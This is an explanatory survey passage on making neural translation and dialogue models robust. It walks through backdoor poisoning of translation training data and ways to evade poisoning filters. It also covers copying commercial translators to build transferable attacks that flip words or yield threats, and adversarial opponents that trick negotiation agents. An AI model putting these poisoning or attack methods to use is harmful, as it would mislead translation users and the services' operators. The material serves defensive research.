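A separate cleaner discards the original spelling, including anything it was wrong to change. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Neural Machine Translation with Multi-task Learning*, kept both versions available. Their encoder reads the noisy sentence x′. One decoder writes the clean source sentence x, and another writes the translation y while attending to both the encoder's vectors and the first decoder's. Training maximizes

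λ log P(x | x′) + (1 − λ) log P(y | x′, x)

with λ set to 0.5, so restoring the source and translating it count equally. (*Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, a 2020 paper, likewise gives denoising and translation separate decoder channels.)

In use, the first decoder's beam search produces k clean versions, and the second produces k translations of each. The system ranks all k² results by the same weighted sum.

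Training requires a noisy source, a clean source and a translation for every sentence, and such data are rare. Zhou and colleagues generated the missing parts with machine translation. For ordinary French–English pairs, they produced noisy French by translating the English back with a model also trained on Reddit posts, adding a tag to request Reddit style. For Reddit pairs, they produced the clean French with a standard system.

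The model was tested on two sets of French Reddit posts. The control was an ordinary transformer trained on the same synthetic noise but without a denoising decoder.

| Model and training | BLEU, 2018 posts | BLEU, 2019 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean text | 22.0 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary, with synthetic noise | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Two decoders, with synthetic noise | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| Ordinary, with synthetic noise and real Reddit text | 34.1 | 36.0 |
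| Two decoders, with synthetic noise and real Reddit text | 31.7 | 32.8 |

The extra decoder added 3.2 points on one test set and nothing on the other. After both models had trained on real Reddit text, the model without the extra decoder did better on both test sets. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of their improvement came from the noisy training data.

The denoised sentences were often wrong. In a post calling the French champions of the double negative, the first decoder replaced the word for "negation" with *voie* (way), and the translation read "double-track". The first decoder also changed *pc* to *peloton* in a sentence about playing on a PC, and the translation contained "pellets". Zhou and colleagues suspect that their synthetic data were too poor to teach proper denoising. They also found that the translation decoder made little use of the denoised sentence.

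### Restoring the model's internal vectors

Noisy input can also be cleaned inside the model, by repairing the word vectors instead of correcting the sentence. Xu, Aw and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Addressing the Vulnerability of NMT in Input Perturbations*, with a method called context-enhanced reconstruction. In a transformer, each word's vector draws on the other words through a step called self-attention, so one odd word can distort the vectors of its neighbors.

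1. Replace each source word, with a probability of 10%, by one of 10,000 made-up words. These have no spelling, only embeddings that start at random and change during training.
2. Run both the clean and the altered sentence through self-attention, giving vectors c and c′ at each layer.
3. Train a small network R, the noise adaptation layer, to turn c′ back into c by minimizing ‖c − R(c′)‖², summed over the layers.
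4. In the decoder input, replace a tenth of the words by the average embedding of their three nearest neighbors, and train a similar network there.

The full loss is the ordinary translation loss plus the two reconstruction losses. The output of R is used only to compute these losses during training, but it replaces the self-attention output at inference. Switching off this replacement lowered the score by 1.19 BLEU on Chinese social media posts.

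In one such post, the writer used *zei*, which usually means "thief", as slang for "very". An ordinary transformer translated the phrase as "take points thief fast", while the new model produced "score points quickly". Because *zei* is a real word, a cleaner that only corrects spelling would leave it alone, so this approach can help with some words that the masked-language-model cleaner would keep.

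The table compares Chinese-to-English BLEU scores. SwitchOut is the random-replacement method from the earlier comparison.

| Training | News, average of five sets | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.00 | 22.41 |
| SwitchOut | 45.17 | 23.20 |
| Doubly adversarial inputs | 44.96 | 22.74 |
| Context-enhanced reconstruction | 46.01 | 24.04 |

Doubly adversarial inputs made almost no difference here, which adds to the mixed replication results for that method. Training with made-up words as noise improved the social media scores nearly twice as much as the other kinds of noise that Xu and colleagues tried. They suggest this is because random real words teach the model wrong contexts for those words, a problem made-up words avoid.

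The benefit shrank with more data. A model trained on 25 million sentence pairs and then fine-tuned on social media scored 40.56 without the method and 40.82 with it.

Xu and colleagues chose random changes because they are fast to make and do not depend on a particular model. They did not test inputs chosen to cause an error. The made-up words also only loosely resemble an attacker's misspellings, which the system would split into familiar word pieces. An adaptive attack would have been easy to run, since the repair network is part of the translation model and an attacker with white-box access could compute gradients through it.

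### Poisoned sentence pairs

An attacker who can influence the training data can create a weakness in the model rather than having to find one. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds sentence pairs that teach the model to produce a chosen mistranslation whenever a certain cue appears. *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that made a German-to-English model translate the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees". The model still translated "help" and "refugees" correctly in other contexts, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

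Companies collect much of their training data from bilingual websites, where anyone can publish. At a strict quality threshold, the standard tool for extracting such data accepted 35.2% of the poisoned sentence pairs and 42.3% of the matching clean ones. When 32 of 200,000 training pairs were poisoned, the model produced the malicious translation at least 65% of the time. Attacking a common word in a large dataset took more poisoned pairs. With 29.6 million pairs, including 6,356 clean examples of the word, 512 poisoned pairs produced the malicious translation 0.9% of the time, and 4,096 produced it 87.3% of the time.

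*Putting words into the system's mouth*, a 2021 paper, showed that attackers could also poison text in one language, which developers often translate by machine to make extra training pairs. Repeating the trusted pairs more often during training gave partial protection but lowered BLEU by more than 2 points. According to the paper, a detector probably could not identify doctored sentences precisely without knowing the attacker's target.

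### Finding the planted words

*Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) introduces a filter for poisoned translations called DOA (Detect Outlier Alignment). Poisoned translations tend to contain something that is missing from the source and reads awkwardly, so DOA checks for both signs.

1. Link the words of each sentence to those of its translation with an automatic alignment tool, and list the matching fragments.
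2. Skip fragment pairs that occur ten times or fewer, and sample sentences containing each of the others.
3. Edit the fragment on the English side by deleting one word, deleting all of it, or replacing it with the most common alternative translation.
4. Score each sentence before and after the edit with GPT-2, a language model that rates how natural the English is.
5. If an edit improves nearly all the sampled sentences by a set margin, remove every pair containing that fragment. For deletions, "nearly all" means 90%.

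Suppose the attacker has planted "dopey" before "Albert Einstein" in many translations, as in "He also met dopey Albert Einstein at Princeton University". The filter lists "dopey Albert Einstein" as a translation of the German name. If deleting "dopey" improves 46 of 50 sampled sentences (92%) by the required margin, the filter removes the whole group.

Wang and colleagues poisoned German–English and Czech–English data in several ways and trained one model on each poisoned dataset and another on its filtered version. They then counted how often the planted text appeared in the models' translations of 100 sentences containing the cue. "Caught" is the share of poisoned pairs that the filter removed, and all figures are percentages.

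| Attack | Planted text | German: caught | German: success before → after | Czech: caught | Czech: success before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion beside a real phrase | word | 78.1 | 89.1 → 20.0 | 49.2 | 89.3 → 23.3 |
| Insertion beside a real phrase | phrase | 49.2 | 83.0 → 41.3 | 2.0 | 78.3 → 76.3 |
| Insertion with a nonsense cue | word | 60.0 | 46.2 → 27.7 | 60.0 | 91.2 → 0.0 |
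| Insertion with a nonsense cue | phrase | 99.7 | 89.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 | 55.8 → 36.8 |
| Substitution | word | 11.5 | 57.9 → 40.5 | 7.8 | 47.0 → 37.0 |
| Insertion in English-only text | word | 69.5 | 34.1 → 5.2 | 76.5 | 38.4 → 12.5 |
| Insertion in English-only text | phrase | 44.2 | 46.3 → 8.1 | 20.3 | 32.0 → 16.3 |
| Insertion that disappears in machine translation | word | 78.0 | 63.8 → 10.7 | 66.2 | 63.8 → 32.3 |

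The paper has probably swapped two of its attack success rates for Czech. It reports that the filter caught every pair with a nonsense cue and a planted phrase, yet the attack still succeeded 36.8% of the time. With a planted word instead of a phrase, the filter caught only 60% of pairs, but the success rate fell to zero. If the filter completely missed two of the five nonsense cues in the planted-word test, an attack that normally works 91.2% of the time would still succeed about 36% of the time on average.

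The filter does little harm to ordinary translation, changing BLEU by at most 0.3. Many of the pairs it removed were clean, but these were a small share of the whole dataset, about 300 pairs in the substitution tests.

Attack success after filtering also varied widely between cases. For phrases planted beside real German words, it averaged 41.3% with a standard deviation of 45.9. The filter missed the attacks on "vaccine" and "immigrant", while success in the other cases was close to zero. An attacker who could try several phrases against the filter would use one that gets through, so the drop in average success overstates how well the filter protects against such an attacker.

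Substitution is the more serious gap in filtering with GPT-2, because "We must stop immigrants" is as fluent as "We must help immigrants", and GPT-2 is not given the German source that would show which translation is correct.

### Attackers who know the filter

Wang and colleagues thought it exceedingly unlikely that an attacker would also corrupt GPT-2 to score the planted text favorably, and they did not test this. Their alignment tool learned from the poisoned data and still helped to find many of the planted fragments. But an attacker who knows the filter does not need to corrupt GPT-2, because he can choose wording that it already scores as natural. He could also vary the wording so that no fragment occurs more than ten times. In the web-poisoning experiments, 16 poisoned pairs in 200,000 were enough for a success rate of about 60%, although those pairs were all meant to teach the model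 the same translation.

The number of poisoned examples that remain after cleaning can thus matter more than the share removed. For large language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that a larger dataset offers little protection by itself. In the translation experiments with a common word, however, the thousands of clean examples of that word made the attack harder.

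*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021) proposes cleaning the input of translation and dialogue models that may already have a backdoor, without retraining them. Wang and colleagues object that deleting or changing part of a sentence can leave its translation incomplete.

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also filters the training data, but uses the source sentence as well as the translation. The method compares each training translation with a small trusted model's translation of the same sentence and flags those with little overlap. It then groups the flagged translations by wording and discards the tight groups, because planted text such as "Get out of my way!" makes translations resemble one another. On Chinese–English data, this reduced attack success against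 a seven-billion-parameter language model from 80–92% to zero. Translating the inputs into another language and back, an older way to remove cues, left attack success at 58–83%.

These results are much stronger than DOA's, but they too depend on how the attacker words the planted text. Changing a single word, such as using "stop" for "help", would leave most of the overlap intact, and the attacker could make the surrounding sentences as varied as clean ones.

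Filters that rely on a good language model are also hard to use for languages with little text. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) poisoned only the Malay–Javanese part of a multilingual model's training data. When they replaced words in existing translations, at least 97% of the poisoned pairs passed each of two standard data-quality checks. Across their attacks, the planted words appeared in 13 to 20% of the tested translations from Indonesian to English, a language pair whose training data they had not poisoned.

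## Defenses that change how the output is chosen

Instead of cleaning a sentence or a dataset, a defense can change how the system chooses its output, because the same probabilities can lead to different translations under different decoding methods. It can change how the decoder uses the source sentence, which of several candidate translations the system returns, or how much randomness enters the choice.

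A dialogue model that samples its replies may occasionally produce a malicious one that greedy decoding would never produce, but a system that draws many samples can compare them and discard those that differ from the rest. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) describes several ways to choose among candidates. Reranking sorts them by a second score, majority voting returns the most common answer, and minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the candidate most similar to the others.

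### Dual-channel decoding

In *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Passban, Saladi and Liu give the decoder a second job while it learns to translate. All its layers except the last serve both jobs. The last layer comes in two versions, one that writes the translation and one that writes the correct spelling of any misspelled source words. Take the German sentence *alle anderen waren anderer meinung* ("all of the others were of a different opinion"), with *anderen* misspelled as *andare*. The translation channel has to write the English sentence, and the denoising channel has to write *anderen*. The training loss is

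L = 0.9 L_translation + 0.1 L_denoising

To do well on both tasks, the shared layers must carry information about which source words are wrong and what they should have been. The two-decoder system of Zhou and colleagues rewrites the whole source sentence, even after training. In this method, the second channel writes only the corrected words, and the system drops it after training, so translation takes no longer than before. Despite its name, the method changes how the decoder learns to read the source and does not change the decoding method.

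Passban and colleagues trained an existing English–German transformer for another 50,000 steps, with one misspelled word in half of the sentences. They compared dual-channel decoding with ordinary training on the same kind of noise and with two other methods of their own. One appends the correct spellings to the end of the reference translation. The other trains the encoder to produce the same summary vector for a noisy sentence that a second, frozen encoder produces for the clean one. For the test, they replaced 5 to 30% of all words with recorded human misspellings. These are BLEU scores for models that read pieces of words.

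| Training | Into German: clean | 10% noise | 30% noise | Into English: clean | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 28.46 | 21.58 | 11.89 | 28.04 | 21.61 | 11.48 |
| Misspelled text | 28.80 | 27.01 | 21.84 | 28.46 | 28.22 | 27.51 |
| Corrections appended | 28.96 | 26.65 | 21.16 | 28.73 | 28.51 | 27.63 |
| Matched encoders | 29.49 | 27.68 | 22.63 | 28.52 | 28.25 | 27.50 |
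| Dual-channel decoding | 28.91 | 26.89 | 21.47 | 28.65 | 28.40 | 27.65 |

Almost all of the gain comes from training on misspelled text. The paper's results, which also cover models that read whole words or single characters, include 24 comparisons on noisy text between dual-channel decoding and plain training on misspellings. Adding the second channel changed BLEU by −0.37 to +0.38, and by less than 0.1 on average.

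Passban and colleagues claim that their models show no deterioration when up to 10% of the words are misspelled. This is true for translation into English when the models are compared with the undefended model's score on clean text. For translation into German, dual-channel decoding scored 1.6 points below that baseline.

The results for translation into English may overstate the model's robustness. The model lost only one point with 30% of the German words misspelled, but the training and test errors came from the same published lists of misspellings. The paper does not mention reserving any for the test, so the models may have learned many of the listed errors individually. An attacker can use misspellings that are not on any list, and the experiments include no attacks, targeted or untargeted.

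### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Beam search looks for the single most probable translation, which may be a strange one. There are usually many good ways to translate a sentence, and they divide the probability among themselves, so one bad output can end up more probable than any single good one. Minimum Bayes risk decoding avoids this by asking how similar a translation is to the model's other likely translations. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, drew up to 100 random samples s₁, …, sₙ from the model and returned

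y* = the sample sᵢ with the largest (1/n) Σⱼ u(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where u is a measure of similarity between two sentences, usually chrF in their experiments. The samples serve both as the candidates and as stand-ins for the unknown correct translation.

Suppose the model draws five translations, each five words long, of a sentence about a policeman helping protesters. Here u is the share of word positions at which two translations have the same word. The samples are invented.

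| Sample | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| the officer helps the protesters | 0.64 |
| the policeman helps the demonstrators | 0.64 |
| the officer assists the marchers | 0.60 |
| the constable supports the demonstrators | 0.60 |
| the officer arrests the demonstrators | 0.68 |

The one harmful translation ranks first here, although the policeman is helping in all four of the others. It ranks first because it uses the most common noun at both the start and the end, and because a wrong verb lowers its score no more than a synonym would. A sentence about something else would come last because it would match only itself.

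Müller and Sennrich expected minimum Bayes risk decoding to help when beam search picks an output that is probable but unlike the other probable outputs. They tested this by replacing some translations in the training data with copies of the source sentence. When about 10% of the training pairs were copies, around half of beam search's outputs were copies too, compared with fewer than 10% of the method's outputs. With 5 to 25% copies in the training data, the method beat beam search by a wide margin, more than 10 BLEU for Arabic to German. They concede that the test is artificial, since copies are easy to filter out of a dataset.

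They also trained a German-to-English model on medical text and tested it on four other kinds, including law and film subtitles. Minimum Bayes risk decoding produced fewer hallucinations than beam search and scored higher on two of the four. On text like the training data, it came close to beam search but did not beat it.

None of these experiments altered the input or had a target output. The results therefore suggest that the method works against outputs that are wrong throughout, but they don't show whether it works against an attacker who plants one word and leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

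Evidence from ordinary translation suggests that single wrong words are a weak point. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET as the similarity measure and 100 samples per sentence. One chosen translation gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician named Green left a band, and another misspelled the Algerian president's name. In several such cases, most of the samples had the right number or name.

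In a manual check, 4.6% of numbers were wrong in translations chosen with a version of chrF, 7.2% with one version of COMET and 16.6% with a later one. Beam search translated more numbers correctly than any of these. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on artificial examples of the errors, but this only partly fixed the problem.

A targeted attack would probably need more effort against a decoder that samples several outputs and chooses the consensus than against beam search. If an edit gives the attacker's word a probability of 0.40 and leaves the correct word at 0.35, beam search may choose the attacker's word, but that word would appear in only about 40% of the samples. An attacker who knew about the sampling could keep editing until the word appeared in most of them, and the consensus would then favor it.

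### A targeted test from speech recognition

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, transcribed a speech recording several times, adding fresh random noise each time, and combined the transcriptions by a vote. The noise is meant to swamp the attacker's much smaller change.

Olivier and Raj transcribed many noisy versions of a recording, lined up the transcriptions, and took the most common word at each position. Voting on whole sentences did not work, because 100 noisy versions typically gave 100 different transcriptions. At their higher noise level, combining 16 transcriptions cut the share of wrong words from 63% to 50% for a model trained on clean speech, and from 16% to 12% for a model also trained on noisy speech.

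They then attacked the defended system with full knowledge of the defense, averaging gradients over 16 random runs to allow for the noise. The targeted attack tried to make the system output one of three preset sentences, such as "Really short test string". To get even part of the target sentence transcribed, the attacker had to alter the recording ten times as much as without the defense.

This is a good result against a strong attacker, but it does not carry over directly to translation. Adding faint hiss to a recording does not change its content. The nearest equivalent for text is replacing random words, and a few replacements can change what a sentence means.

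### Attacks built on a copied translator

Commercial translation services keep their models' parameters secret, which rules out a direct white-box attack. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, showed that an attacker can get around this by submitting sentences to the service and training a copy of the model on the translations. The attacker has full access to the copy and can try the attacks that work on it against the original.

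Wallace and colleagues first copied models that they had trained themselves. A German-to-English transformer scored 34.6 BLEU, and its copy scored 34.4. A copy with a different design, trained on a different kind of text, scored 33.8 but needed three times as much data. The copies also behaved like the originals. The first copy's outputs scored 69.7 BLEU when compared with the original's, while the outputs of two transformers trained on the same data from different random starting points scored 62.1 when compared with each other.

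The commercial systems were hardly more difficult to copy. Wallace and colleagues used about 4.5 million English sentences and their German translations to build copies of Google Translate, Bing and Systran that scored within 0.6 BLEU of the originals. A copy of Google's Nepali-to-English system scored 22.0 BLEU, compared with 22.1 for the original. They estimate that the English–German data would cost an attacker from about $10 to $12,800, depending on how the attacker accesses the service.

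Two of the four attacks by Wallace and colleagues target a chosen output. In a targeted flip, the attacker changes a few input words to turn one particular word of the translation into another. One flip made Google translate a cry for help in 102°F heat as a complaint about 22°C (72°F). For the measured trials, the researchers picked a random German word that had an antonym and tried to turn it into that antonym. In the second attack, the attacker looks for gibberish that the system translates as something vulgar or threatening, such as "I will bomb the country". Both trials used the same 200 sentences, and the figures are percentages.

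| Attack | Measure | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Succeeded on the copy | 87.5 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Targeted flip | Share of those that also worked on the original | 22.0 | 12.0 | 23.0 |
| Targeted flip | Worked on both, of all inputs | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Malicious nonsense | Succeeded on the copy | 88.0 | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| Malicious nonsense | Share of those that also worked on the original | 17.5 | 14.5 | 11.0 |
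| Malicious nonsense | Worked on both, of all inputs | 15 | 13 | 10 |

So an attacker with no access to the service's parameters could reverse a given word in roughly one sentence out of five to ten. Attacks built on an ordinary transformer trained on public data worked on Google only 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks built on the copy.

The other two attacks use a phrase that disrupts any sentence the attacker adds it to. One phrase made Systran's translations almost unrecognizable, with a BLEU score of 5.46 against Systran's earlier output, while random additions of the same length left scores of about 60. Another made Bing leave out everything after it in 76 of 100 trials. An attacker could use this to hide part of a message from a reader who relies on the translation.

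The flip rates probably include some false successes. Wallace and colleagues barred the attack from inserting the target word or its synonyms into the input, but they let it change the source word whose translation it was trying to flip. Wu and colleagues reran the attack on an English-to-Chinese transformer, with the easier goal of making a word disappear from the translation. It succeeded on 45.6% of inputs, but in 67.7% of those cases the attack had removed the source word, so the model was right to leave out the translation. Excluding those cases leaves a success rate of about 15%. When they allowed changes only to the other words and tested for the loss of every dictionary translation, the success rate was 34%. Human raters found only 26% of a sample of these altered sentences fully meaningful.

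### Returning a translation that misleads the copier

The defense of Wallace and colleagues tries to worsen any model trained to copy a translation service. For some sentences, the service returns a slightly different translation, chosen because it is a bad one to learn from.

A copier trains by moving his model's parameters against the gradient of the loss. Let g be the gradient for the service's real translation y, and g̃ the gradient for a substitute ỹ. If the copier trains on ỹ with a small step of size η, his loss on y changes by about

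−η g · g̃ = −η |g| |g̃| cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. At a small angle, learning the substitute also teaches the copy the real translation. At 90 degrees it teaches the copy nothing about y, and beyond 90 degrees it makes the copy worse at y. The service cannot see the copier's parameters, so it computes the gradients on ten saved stages of a transformer that it has trained itself.

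1. Translate the sentence as usual to get y, and compute g.
2. Generate 100 alternatives, 20 by each of five methods. Two are forms of beam search and three are forms of sampling.
3. Discard every alternative whose BLEU score against y is below a threshold of 70, 80 or 90.
4. Compute the gradient for each remaining alternative, and select the one with the largest angle from g.
5. Return it if the angle is larger than the average on a set of validation sentences. If it is smaller, or if no alternative passed the threshold, return y.

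In this example with invented numbers, the model has only two parameters, g is (1, 0), and the average angle is 40 degrees.

| Alternative | BLEU against y | Gradient | Angle from g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | (0.9, 0.3) | 18° |
| B | 84 | (0.6, 0.8) | 53° |
| C | 74 | (0, 1) | 90° |
| D | 55 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 127° |

With a threshold of 90, only A remains, and its angle is too small, so the service returns y. With a threshold of 80 it returns B, and with 70 it returns C. D would do the most damage to the copy but differs too much from the real translation.

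In a published example, the original translation is "other places in the country had similar rooms", and the alternatives include "other sites in the country" and "another place in the country". These are harmless, but a BLEU threshold does not reliably exclude harmful alternatives. The German sentence in which the policeman arrests the protesters scores 75, so a threshold of 70 would accept it if the model generated it. Wallace and colleagues measured the loss of translation quality only in BLEU, which would not reveal such a case.

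### How far the defense reduced transfer

Wallace and colleagues tested the defense on their own German-to-English model. They trained a copy with the same design on the same source sentences, used 400 validation sentences to build malicious nonsense attacks against the copy, and tried those attacks on the original. Without the defense, 38% of the attacks also worked on the original.

Some attacks would transfer even without copying, because models of similar design trained on similar text make similar mistakes. When two transformers were trained on separate halves of the data, 11.5% of attacks transferred from one to the other, which gives an estimate of this baseline. Copying therefore accounts for the remaining 38 − 11.5 = 26.5 points. At the strictest setting, a threshold of 90, the defense removed (38 − 32.5) / 26.5, or 21%, of that excess.

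| BLEU threshold | Transfer (%) | Share of excess removed (%) | BLEU between outputs of copy and original | Real translation returned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 38.0 | 0 | 69.7 | 100 |
| 90 | 32.5 | 21 | 63.9 | 73 |
| 80 | 29.5 | 32 | 57.8 | 62 |
| 70 | 27.0 | 42 | 53.5 | 71 |

Even with a threshold of 70, more than a quarter of the attacks worked. The floor is a rough estimate, and a different one would change the shares. With 400 sentences, chance alone could plausibly produce the 5.5-point drop at the threshold of 90, but not the 11-point drop at 70. The copy's drift from the original is still notable, because the service had returned its real translation for most sentences.

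The defense makes translations worse for everyone who uses the service. In one setting, the service's score fell from 34.6 to 33.8 BLEU, while the copy's fell from 34.5 to 32.7. That is better than running a worse translator, which would hurt both equally, but honest users still lose 0.8 points. Thresholds below 70 caused large losses. The service also has to generate 100 extra translations of every sentence and compute gradients for them on ten saved models. It can do this work in parallel, but the extra computation would be a serious expense for a free service with millions of users.

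### What the transfer test left out

Wallace and colleagues did not retest targeted flips under the defense. The result for nonsense is a poor substitute because the two attacks transferred at different rates. Flips worked about twice as often as nonsense on Systran but slightly less often on Bing. A flip also has to change one word of an otherwise sensible sentence, and a copy that agrees less with the original may be a worse guide for such a precise change. The defense might therefore work better against flips than against nonsense.

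Attacks that use nonsense input are also easier to stop by other means. As Wallace and colleagues point out, a language model can detect ungrammatical input, so a service could refuse to translate gibberish without altering its translations. A fluent sentence with one or two changed words would pass such a check.

The defense doesn't change the translation model's parameters, so it does nothing against an attacker who already has the model and can compute attacks on it directly. It also doesn't help against an attacker who collected translations before the service turned it on. Attackers can still find every input that already produced a harmful translation, and the defense only makes the search less efficient for those who rely on a copy of the model.

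A copier who knows about the defense could also try to undo it, for example by training his copy further on human translations. Wallace and colleagues did not test this, but more recent work on language models gives some reason to expect it to work. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, protect a model by a similar principle, applied to each word as the model writes it. They add a term to the log probability of every possible next word, which is larger the more that word would harm a stand-in copier who trained on it:

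log p(w) / τ + λ Δ(w)

Here τ is the sampling temperature, Δ(w) is the estimated harm to the copier, and λ sets the strength of the defense. The protected model could still answer 70% of school mathematics problems correctly, while copiers trained on its written solutions ended up worse than if they had not trained on them.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that the same defense looks effective or ineffective depending on how many queries the copier can make and what kind of access he has. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that when the defense was set to low or moderate strength, further training removed most of the harm to the copy. Both groups measured how well the copy solved problems, but not whether attacks built on it transferred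 to the original. In the translation experiments, however, the copy's quality and the transfer rate fell together, so a copier who restores the copy's quality may also recover some of the transfer rate.

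## Training dialogue agents on adversarial turns

A translation system gives one output for each sentence, but a dialogue agent converses over several turns, so an attacker can adapt to its replies while working toward a goal. That goal can be an outcome rather than a particular sentence. For example, someone haggling with a sales agent wants a low price, however the agent words its consent. An attacker can have three kinds of control over such an agent.

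| Kind of control | What counts as success | Example with a sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing a reply | the reply gets worse in any way | it answers a question about delivery with a remark about colors |
| Steering an outcome | the conversation ends in the result the attacker wanted, whatever the wording | it sells at half price |
| Dictating words | the agent writes a word or sentence the attacker chose | it writes a particular insult |

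Two early studies of adversarial training for dialogue dealt with the first two kinds.

### Replies that change too easily or too little

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, looked for two faults. An over-sensitive model changes its reply when the user's wording changes but the meaning doesn't, while an over-stable model gives the same reply when the meaning changes. They tested for over-sensitivity with five kinds of edit that should not change the reply, and for over-stability with two that should.

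The main model was VHRED, a recurrent network trained on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The F1 score combines precision and recall for the technical verbs, such as "install", that the model's reply shares with the human one. VHRED scored only 5.94 out of 100 on unedited chats, partly because many replies can suit the same question.

For the first five edits, Niu and Bansal took the trained model and continued training it on edited conversations paired with the original human replies. This would be the wrong training for the other two edits, because "Sure, I will bring you some coffee" is a bad reply to "I don't want some coffee". For these they added a margin loss. With s for the original conversation, a for the altered one and t for the reply, the loss is

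L = −log P(t | s) + max( 0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s) )

with M set to 0.1. The first term keeps the reply likely after the original conversation. The second penalizes the model unless the reply is clearly less likely after the altered one. Suppose the coffee reply has a probability of 0.020 after the original request and 0.019 after the negated one. The penalty is then 0.05, and it disappears once the second probability drops to 0.018. This is a mild demand, since a reply can become 10% less likely and still be the model's first choice.

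A trained model already meets the condition for most human replies, so Niu and Bansal used the model's own greedily decoded reply as t in the second term.

The table gives VHRED's F1 for technical verbs. In the last two rows, a lower score on edited text is better.

| Edit | Example of the result | Edited text, before retraining | Edited text, after | Original text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | I don't want to you go | 6.10 | 6.47 | 6.42 |
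| Dropped function words | Ben ate carrot | 5.49 | 6.23 | 6.29 |
| Paraphrase from a word list | She purchased a bicycle | 5.38 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
| Paraphrase by a neural model | What's your age | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
| Grammar errors | how to installs it | 5.60 | 5.93 | 6.05 |
| Negation | I don't want some coffee | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| Antonym | You need to uninstall Ubuntu | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |

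Neural paraphrases lowered the agents' performance the most, and retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. Some of the loss may reflect changes in meaning rather than a weakness in the agents, because human raters gave the paraphrases only 3.26 out of 5 for preserving meaning. For example, one paraphrase turned a request for ideas on how to fix something into "you don't know about options to fix?"

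Training on all five meaning-preserving edits together raised the score on original text to 6.74. In 100 comparisons, human judges preferred this model's replies 49 times and the ordinary model's 28 times. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the edits. Swapping words had not lowered VHRED's score, yet training on swaps improved it. Niu and Bansal checked the margin loss by repeating the training with random conversations in place of the altered ones, which made no significant difference. They report no similar control for the five meaning-preserving edits, such as extra training on unedited conversations.

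Before retraining, negation and antonyms did not significantly change the F1 scores. Niu and Bansal conclude from this that the models ignored the change in meaning, but their similarity measurements suggest that the replies did change. On a scale where 1 means identical average word embeddings, VHRED's replies before and after negation had a similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.71 for swapped words. The F1 scores are so low that two quite different replies can match the human reply equally badly.

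Retraining on negation lowered the F1 on negated text from 6.06 to 5.01 without hurting the score on original text, so the model had become more sensitive to negation rather than worse overall. The margin loss only trains the model to avoid a particular reply, so the model did not necessarily learn a good answer. In one example, a user suggests reinstalling startup software, and the ordinary model gives the same reply when "don't" is added to the suggestion. The retrained model changes its reply, but only to say twice that it doesn't know how to do that.

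A second task gave stronger evidence of over-stability. Two copies of an agent, each with a private list, had to chat and make guesses to find the one entry their lists shared. They succeeded 94% of the time with normal messages and 95% when random words replaced everything except the names of entities. Misleading names reduced the success rate to 77%. Niu and Bansal did not retrain this agent.

All these experiments are about disturbing a reply. Niu and Bansal made the edits without looking at the model's outputs, so there was no adversary to retrain. They tested the retrained models on new conversations with the same kinds of edit.

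### A bargaining game with a hostile opponent

Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, gave the adversary something to win. (Cheng and Hsieh had also worked on *Seq2Sick*.) Their target was a negotiation agent from Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*

In the game, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player's private values for the items add up to 10. The players chat, and when one of them ends the conversation, each records the split it thinks they agreed on. Both score zero if the records conflict or if they make no deal.

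Lewis and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It wrote fluently but was too willing to compromise. They then used reinforcement learning to improve a copy of the agent, with the unchanged original as its opponent. This training made choices that led to higher scores more likely.

Cheng and colleagues measured an attack by its advantage, the adversary's average score minus the target's. They also changed a rule so that the adversary always takes whatever the target's recorded choice leaves over, which prevents the records from conflicting. This is realistic if the agent draws up the contract and the attacker only has to sign it. In the original game, both players would often score nothing if a confused agent recorded the wrong items, whereas under the new rule the adversary benefits from the agent's confusion.

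In the black-box setting, the adversary sees the target's messages and final choice. One adversary used reinforcement learning, with its advantage over the target as the reward. In one game it said "take book you get rest", and the target answered "deal" and claimed only the book. The adversary got the four hats and the ball and won 9 points to 2. Another black-box attack, which reused closing sentences from the learned adversary, did not work.

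The white-box adversary, which has the target's parameters, writes an ordinary message and then changes two words of it.

- The reactive attack makes the target end the conversation at once and record a bad deal.
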